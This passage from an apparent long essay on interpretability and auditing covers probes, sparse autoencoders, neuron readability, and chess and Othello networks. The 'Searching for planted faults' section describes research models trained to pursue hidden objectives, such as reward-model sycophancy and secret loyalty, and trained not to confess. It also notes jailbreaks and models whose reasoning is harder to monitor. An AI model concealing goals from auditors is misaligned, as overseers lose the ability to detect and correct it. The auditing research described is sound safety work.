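Using ordinary numbers also lets small errors accumulate. To predict a long orbit, a network uses each prediction as input for the next, and the errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to correct for errors in its input. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the best networks that used bins.

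The model still did not represent forces precisely. When it could attend to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The model had apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, as Kepler might have done.

The last change was to let the network attend to only the two most recent positions. Two points are too few to determine an ellipse by its shape alone, but they are enough for Newton's method:

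r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it toward the sun. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where its acceleration is 1, and the time step is 0.2. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity adds (−0.040, 0), so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle.

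A network given only two positions has to compute that bend, which corresponds to the force. As expected, the probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

So transformers can learn to represent gravitational forces, and the 2025 failure was not inevitable. But Liu and colleagues used a simpler world, with one planet per system and a sun of constant mass, so their network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also relied on probes and did not repeat the test of training the network on new tasks, so it is unclear whether the network would apply Newton's law to those tasks.

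The Keplerian network, which had the longer window, predicted orbits more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Developers who chose on accuracy would keep it. It models a planet orbiting a sun well, but a physicist should not trust it to predict the path of a comet that passes close to Jupiter.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Even a network that passes the compression and distinction tests may use several methods. If Othello-GPT always worked out the board before the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying their board probe and the network's final readout at every layer. From about move 30, they could often read all the legal moves from an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common toward the end of the game. The result was similar when they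 checked only the squares that made the moves legal.

Late in the game most of the board is full, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the network's internal board after move 30 still changed its predictions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both simpler rules and its internal board. The probe also became less accurate late in the game, so an Othello player who had checked only openings would have overestimated the probe's accuracy.

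*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim analysis whose authors include Adam Karvonen, looks at how the network computes the board and the moves. One rule the team found marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, roughly, if B4 and C4 are occupied and someone has just played A4. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the error.

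The team also found neurons that detect the patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the later layers identified about three quarters of the 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are never legal in the first few moves. The team's best guess was that the network uses many independent rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single algorithm.

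Some readers of the analysis questioned the contrast between one coherent model and many rules of thumb. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks, which would look like unrelated rules if a computer ran them all at once. A transformer can hardly avoid running many checks at once, because replaying a game move by move can take 60 steps and Othello-GPT has only eight layers.

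This seems right, and it means many local rules can add up to a coherent model. Othello-GPT's high scores for compression and distinction suggest that its rules mostly agree. But local rules limit what one can infer from a test. A network with separate rules for each corner of the board might handle the top left correctly but not the bottom right, whereas a program that uses the same procedure everywhere will handle both correctly if it handles either one correctly.

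Not all networks are limited to local rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess network Leela represents the best moves later in a line of play, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions.

### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that the usual way of training networks tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as adding apples one way and bricks another. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

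Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by computing a color from the coordinates of each point. One of these networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture in the conventional way to draw the same skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

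The networks were very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and some neurons corresponded to the mouth or the eyes. Changing one weight might widen the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network had no such symmetry until its final layer, and changing its weights distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

The disorder might come from describing the network in the wrong terms, as with Othello's black and white discs. Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing many weights at once in random directions, a method that does not depend on how one describes the neurons. Only the bred skull still varied sensibly. They suggest that the order in which features develop matters. The ancestors of the bred skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, whereas conventional training optimized for the final picture from the start.

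The evidence for large language models is much weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that the fracture might persist beneath correct answers, as it did in the skull example. That is possible, but behavior alone can't test the hypothesis if wrong answers support it and right answers don't count against it.

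Later work suggests that conventional training does not always produce disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained similar picture-drawing networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer. The remaining neurons were more symmetrical, and the picture more often stayed recognizable when a weight changed, but only if the network had a suitable number of layers. Three standard ways of removing weights had no such effect.

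Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, paired a network with a second one that learns to compress and reconstruct its activations. They trained the first network both to do its task and to have activations that are easy to compress, which favors regular patterns. Its internal pictures of a butterfly became visibly more orderly. In a separate test on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, a transformer trained this way generalized to new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this paper and the original hypothesis. Neither result shows that the method produces orderly representations in large language models.

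The skull is a warning about repair in particular. The trained network drew every point correctly, so no test of its output could have found the fault, which appeared only when someone changed the network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) likewise describes fracture as a difference between representations that agree on all the observed data but respond differently to interventions. If a medical network has separate mechanisms for iron deficiency in men and in women, a doctor could correct a mistake in one and leave the same mistake in the other.

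### From tested cases to untested ones

Suppose an Othello player reads 200 boards from a network and finds them all correct. She can reasonably expect correct boards in similar games at the same stage. She has much less reason to expect them in games with unusual openings, or to assume that the network would use the board if someone trained it to judge who was winning.

She can extend her conclusion by comparing cases that should agree. She could reach the same board through several orders of play and compare the moves the network predicts will be legal several turns later. She could also rotate a whole game by 180 degrees, which produces another legal game, and check that the predictions rotate with it. Any disagreement reveals an error, even if she doesn't know which answer is right. She doesn't need access to the network's weights for either test.

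A doctor could do something similar by describing the same patient to the network in several ways and comparing its diagnoses and next few recommendations. But medicine has no set rules for when two histories amount to the same state, so a medical expert has to decide which differences the network should ignore. For example, it should not matter whether a patient mentions the rash or the fever first, but it may matter a great deal which one appeared first.

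## What an audit must cover, and who can carry it out

Comparing cases that should agree can reveal errors nobody predicted, but only in the cases an expert thinks to compare. An audit has to cover more than those cases. For example, before a hospital relies on a diagnostic network, it needs to know which errors and biases the network has and which it does not.

Probes are poorly suited to the second question because they find only what someone has thought to look for. If nobody suspects that the network tracks which brand of scanner took an image, nobody will train a probe to check.

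Even with more test cases, an auditor can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a share p of patients, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 cases without a fault, an auditor can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than 1% of patients, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A fault that affects one patient in 10,000 would go undetected in 97% of such tests. These figures also assume that future patients resemble the ones tested.

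A complete list of what the network represents would be much better. A doctor could mark whatever looked wrong and treat anything missing from the list as missing from the network. For several years, much of interpretability research was an attempt to produce such lists automatically.

### Splitting activations into features

Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which is a problem for an audit list with one entry per neuron. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This can work if only a few of the concepts are present at once.

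A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions without any labels. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard form:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₁f + b₁

The first line is the encoder. It turns an activation x, which might have 512 numbers, into a much longer list f with one number for each feature. Most of these should be zero. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions in proportion to f. The directions are the columns of W₁, each of length 1, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Training minimizes the average of

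‖x − x̂‖ + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ, and minimizing it tends to leave only a few features active at a time.

Suppose the activations have two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). In a chess network, these might stand for a knight on f3, a pinned bishop and a rook attacking a queen. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and the constants are zero. For the activation (2, 0.3), the encoder computes 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, so only the knight feature is active. The decoder returns (2, 0), so the error is (0, 0.3). With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

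The missing (0, 0.3) might be noise, or it might be how the network represents that White can no longer castle. This SAE has no feature for castling, so a chess master could not tell which from the list of active features.

A lower loss could make the list less accurate. If the SAE raised the knight feature to 2.17 and switched on the pinned-bishop feature at 0.35, it would rebuild the activation almost exactly, and the loss would fall to about 0.25. But the list would include a pin that isn't on the board.

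### Coverage in chess and Othello

Nobody knows which features an SAE ought to find in a language model, so it is hard to tell how many it has missed. Karvonen and colleagues therefore studied Othello-GPT and a chess network with the same architecture. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer. Then they listed every fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3", 768 for chess and 128 for Othello.

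To measure coverage, they treated each feature as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. A detector's precision P is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall R is the share of real cases that it catches. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, a feature that responds to a knight on f3 only after White has castled might have no false positives but detect only 40% of the knights on f3. Its F1 score would be 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.57. Coverage is the average, over all the facts, of the best F1 score that any single feature achieves.

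A second measure, board reconstruction, lets several narrow features share the work. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found the features whose alarms for a given fact were right at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000 games, they counted the fact as true whenever any of those features was on, and compared the resulting board with the real one. These are the best scores for each method:

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
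|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs did much better on the trained networks than on untrained ones, so their features reflect something the networks learned. But with coverage of about one half, most facts have no single feature that represents them. A chess master looking for "knight on f3" might have to find several features, each for a knight on f3 in particular circumstances.

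The probes unsurprisingly outperformed the SAEs, since they were trained with labels. Their scores are still useful because they show that the activations contained nearly all of the board state, so the SAEs failed to capture information that was there.

An auditor of a medical network would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Karvonen and colleagues could pick out the best of their SAEs because they knew the right answers. Increasing the number of features from 4,096 to 8,192 improved both coverage and reconstruction, but the standard measures, which can be computed without the right answers, showed no difference between the two sizes. So an auditor without those answers would have had no reason to prefer the larger SAE.

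The researchers also chose the facts on the list. They added some strategic ones for chess, such as pins, but acknowledge that they may have missed others. A coverage score therefore leaves out features that nobody thought of, which are the most important ones for an audit to find.

### What the reconstruction error hides

One of those standard measures is called loss recovered. Researchers replace a network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction during a run and measure how much worse its predictions become:

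(H − H₀) / (H₁ − H₀)

H₁ is the network's normal prediction loss, H is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when the researchers set the activations to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 7.6 / 8, or 95%.

That 95% can overstate how much of the network's knowledge the SAE has captured. Setting the activations to zero ruins the network, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq also pointed out that an SAE could miss half, or even 90%, of a model's features and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

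This matters for medicine because a model rarely uses its knowledge of rare conditions. If an SAE dropped everything the model had learned about how iron deficiency presents in one small group of patients, the average loss would hardly change.

A more recent paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), supports the worry. It tested four leading types of SAE on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The board-game SAEs did far better, but the results aren't directly comparable because coverage gives partial credit for partial matches, and facts about a board come up constantly in training.

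### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs might still be worth using if they helped with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect whether a user was asking Google's model Gemma 2 for help with something harmful. They chose this task because they expected SAEs to do well on it. A probe that reads only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples, and so work better on new kinds of prompt.

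The researchers deliberately made the test difficult. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's refusal to help. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked the model only to count its words. The researchers kept some of the jailbreaks and some of these harmless prompts out of the training data to test how well the probes worked on them.

Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. Probes that read about 20 features did fit them, but were distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent.

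The SAEs revealed unexpected formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm. The researchers removed these differences before running the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could reveal such accidental patterns about as well.

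*Position*, a 2026 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that both the good and the bad results make sense if SAEs are weak tools for acting on known concepts but strong ones for discovering unknown concepts. This fits the harmful-intent experiment well. A doctor who already suspects a sex bias should use a probe, and one with no particular suspicion could look through SAE features for surprises. But this search can miss concepts, so even if the doctor finds no feature for the scanner, the network may still be using information about it.

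### Reading the neurons directly

An SAE is a second network with errors of its own, and it would be unnecessary if people could read the first network's neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that they mostly can. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

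The dispute is partly about why one neuron responds to different things. If superposition is right, the combination is arbitrary and we can learn almost nothing from it. Cammarata thinks most combinations come from a neuron's growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

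Cammarata also retrained the image-recognition network whose late layers had helped persuade researchers that neurons were hard to interpret. The new version had a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

The 90% is rough, as Cammarata says. It comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many of a neuron's weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one person might count as one job and another as three.

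Other studies support this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

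One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible when judged only by the texts that activate it, but it promotes the same word in both. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John, so an auditor who searched a list of such descriptions for "John" would have missed it.

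*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by colleagues of Cammarata, reports the most detailed measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron tested. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

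This is impressive, but at 95% a description can still be poor at finding rare cases. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and its description gives the wrong answer for 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron responds to them. In 1,000 passages, the description would usually pick out the one real case along with about 50 false ones. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One responds mainly to Colorado but also, rarely, to tornadoes, which an auditor who read only the main description would miss.

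### Legible parts and understood computations

Some researchers were not persuaded by Cammarata. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

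Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right, because Cammarata counted neurons that a person can describe and Hilton estimated how much of the whole model people understand. A doctor might know that one neuron responds to fatigue and another to low iron without knowing how the model combines them, or when a third neuron overrides both. Othello-GPT presented the same difficulty on a small scale. Researchers could say what many of its neurons detected but could not rule out that a single algorithm underlay them. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

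The number of neurons involved makes this harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in their loss within 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

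Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions for one token, at ten seconds each, would take about 800 hours. There are also about 41 billion pairs of neurons that might interact. To inspect one answer, an expert would want only the neurons that matter for it, and Arora and colleagues built a method for tracing those. This makes inspection manageable, but an audit must cover more than the neurons behind a few chosen answers.

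The texts used to test the descriptions also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns in a prompt that were absent from the model's training data. It also sensibly suggests that an explanation should at least predict a model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

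If the new work on neurons holds up, it would help with inspection, because a doctor could look at the model's own parts without first relying on an SAE. It does less to support claims that a fault is absent. In a model with a million neurons, and therefore two million poles, an unexplained 3% would be 60,000 poles, and nobody could rule out that the fault was in one of them.

### Settling for partial answers

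Some researchers who once hoped for complete explanations now have narrower goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems. The team recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, probing it or reading its written reasoning. It recommends more complicated methods only when those fail.

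Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that the company needs to investigate actual misbehavior by its models, which often depends on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

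The case for partial tools is strong when there is a specific problem to solve. In the harmful-intent experiment, a linear probe, which takes little compute, beat a far more elaborate method. A hospital that wants to know whether a model uses patients' sex would do well to take the same approach. But a task-driven approach does not produce the complete list, so it cannot give general assurance that nothing else is wrong. Nanda accepts this. In an interview quoted on a discussion site under the title *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he saw no realistic world in which researchers understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

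### Searching for planted faults

Even if an audit can't rule out a fault, researchers can measure how often auditors find the faults a model has. This requires a model with a known fault and auditors who haven't been told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using methods that included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke odd behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model and did not find it.

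The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it comes from only four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later released a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They trained the models not to confess when asked directly. They also built an AI agent that investigates a model with whatever tools the experimenter allows, so the experimenter can compare tools on the same models.

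The agent's most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. This is encouraging for outsiders, since anyone who can send prompts to a model could do something similar. The team restricted to text failed in the earlier exercise, but this result suggests that text access may still be useful.

Examining neurons can also help, at least when an auditor has two versions of a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. The differences helped an auditor find behaviors that the retraining had introduced. The comparison wouldn't help with errors that were already in the original, which might well include a misplaced town or a mistaken belief about iron deficiency.

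Domain experts could also use planted faults to estimate how many errors they have missed. Suppose a developer secretly gives a model 20 false beliefs about geography, and a geographer finds 15 of them along with 30 errors that nobody planted. She caught three quarters of the planted errors. If she caught the same share of the unplanted ones, the model has about 40 unplanted errors, and she missed about ten of them.

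The weak point is the assumption that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, which AuditBench gives reason to doubt. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing success depended heavily on how they had planted the behavior. Models trained on artificial documents about the behavior were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, and better training against confessing also made audits harder. A geographer who had practiced on easy planted errors would overestimate how many natural ones she had found. The AuditBench behaviors also concern a model's motives and conduct rather than mistakes about a subject, so the results may not apply to maps or medicine.

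### What outsiders can obtain

Most domain experts work outside the companies that build the largest models, so what they can do depends on what those companies release. In 2026, the position is roughly this:

| What the auditor has | What it makes possible | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Consistency tests; searches with many different prompts | Yes | Yes |
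| Activations | Probes; SAEs; reading neurons | Yes | Not publicly |
| Weights | Interventions; comparing versions; repairs | Yes | No |
| Training data | Tracing an error to its source | Rarely, though OLMo is an exception | No |

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. With the weights and a powerful enough computer, an outsider can calculate the activations for any input, and so has everything in the first three rows. Goodfire did not build the Qwen models, but its researchers could examine their neurons because the weights were public. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. A geographer with a laptop could not run a model of that size, but could use published descriptions of its neurons.

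Training data is harder to get, even for open-weight models. Without it, an expert who finds that a model misplaces a town can't easily tell whether the model learned the error from a bad source or produced it from associations between words.

For closed models, outsiders mostly have to rely on the text the models produce, which may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's researchers can examine Claude's activations instead, but a doctor who uses Claude through a chat window can't. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the recent findings about neurons apply to their closed models.

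A company could allow more without giving away its weights. An expert needs only the activations for a set of labelled inputs to train a probe. A geographer could send the company a list of places, and the company could return the activations, or fit the probe itself and report the errors. Interventions would take more cooperation because the company would have to change activations for the geographer during a run. Searching for unknown features would take even more because training an SAE takes a very large number of activations. The geographer would also have to trust the company to run the tests on the model it sells.

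Otherwise, an expert who wants to look inside a model has to choose an open one. If her hospital uses a closed model, what she learns about the open one may not apply to her patients.

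## Whether experts can understand what is found

An expert with full access to a network still has to understand what she finds. Understanding a feature can mean several things, and evidence of one kind of understanding may be weak evidence of the others. Suppose a researcher shows a radiologist a feature from a network that analyzes chest X-rays.

- She *recognizes* the feature if she can see what the images that activate it have in common, or can confirm that a label fits them.
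- She *predicts* it if she can tell whether it will be active on a new image.
- She *learns* from it if studying it makes her better at reading X-rays.
- She *catches an error* with it if it leads her to reject a wrong answer that she would otherwise have accepted.

A feature might respond to fluid around the lungs only when the patient is lying down. A radiologist would recognize fluid in every example but wrongly predict that the feature also responds when patients are standing. She might also predict a feature's responses perfectly even though the feature has nothing to do with the network's mistakes. Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help catch errors, which is the standard with the least evidence behind it.

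### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations before choosing a move.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the network. They wrote each concept as a formula, such as one that equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They used 116 formulas of their own and parts of the formula that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. They then trained linear probes for the concepts at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

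Many of the probes were accurate, though often only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. From then on, accuracy rose quickly through the first ten or so of the network's 20 blocks of layers and levelled off in the later blocks. Probes on the raw input and on the untrained network did much worse, so training had made the concepts easier to read.

The researchers also tested how well material alone could reproduce the network's forecast, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win:

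forecast ≈ tanh(w·d + b)

Here d lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player has than the opponent, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. Dividing each weight in w by the weight for pawns gives the value of each piece in pawns. After 128,000 steps, these values were close to the ones beginners learn, such as nine for a queen.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from four points in training. He had not yet seen the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions, and the version from 32,000 steps had largely stopped doing so. In his view, later versions improved mainly in king safety and in judging which attacks would succeed. The concepts began to influence the network's forecast in the same order, with material first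 and king safety later.

The agreement is encouraging, but Kramnik examined games, not activations. The researchers chose the concepts, and computer programs labelled the positions. The study therefore shows that the network represents many concepts that chess masters have words for, but it doesn't show that a master could recognize them inside the network.

The probes' largest errors show how an expert could misjudge a network. In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's overall score rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network looks slightly ahead, whereas Stockfish looks ahead in its search and not in its scoring formula. An expert who treated Stockfish's score as correct would have reported 12 mistakes that the network probably had not made.

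Human concepts also seem to describe the later layers less well. McGrath and colleagues used an automated method to split the activations there into parts, and could not explain most of the patterns it found. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent the same facts in other terms, as Othello-GPT did with the colors of the discs, or they may represent ideas that human players don't have.

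### Finding concepts that people do not use

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas. They had no labels to train a probe with, so they used AlphaZero's search instead. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several weaker ones. A concept that motivates the preferred line should be more strongly present along it than along the others.

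They represented a concept as a vector v in the network's activation space and solved this problem:

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, zₜ⁻ is the activation after t moves of a weaker line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Minimizing this sum tends to make most entries zero. The problem is convex, so software cannot get stuck on a solution that is only better than nearby ones. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the problem needs a further constraint, such as a difference of at least 1.

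Suppose the preferred line gives the activations (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1), and the weaker line gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1). The differences are (1, 0, 0) and (2, −1, 0). The vector v = (1, 0, 0) scores 1 on the first difference and 2 on the second, so it meets the condition. No vector with a smaller sum meets it, because only the first number in the first difference is nonzero. In this example, the concept is whatever the first activation represents.

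Many vectors would fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers added weaker lines that branch off from the preferred line at later moves. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece. To favor advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

This produced a large number of vectors, many of them useless or already familiar to chess players. The researchers first kept only those they could teach to another network. For each vector, they collected positions where it separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a weaker one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them to match the final version's move probabilities, and tested it on the rest. As a control,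 they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned more slowly. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers collected the network's activations on grandmasters' games and on AlphaZero's own games, and found the main directions along which each set varies. A concept's novelty is

min ‖v − Σβᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σγᵢaᵢ‖²

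where hᵢ are directions from the human games, aᵢ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that give the best fit. For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the only human direction is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's only direction is (0.6, 0.8). The best human approximation is (0.6, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.64. AlphaZero's direction leaves none, so the novelty is 0.64. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive however many directions they used, which removed a further 27.1%.

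This is a sensible filter but an imperfect measure of what people know. A positive score means a direction is less prominent in the positions grandmasters reach, but they might know the idea well and seldom get a chance to use it.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or explanations for the concepts and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

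| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The published paper gives the last grandmaster's second score as 7 out of 15, but 7 out of 16 fits the gain it reports. It also fits the percentages in Schut (2025), *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis that describes the same experiment.

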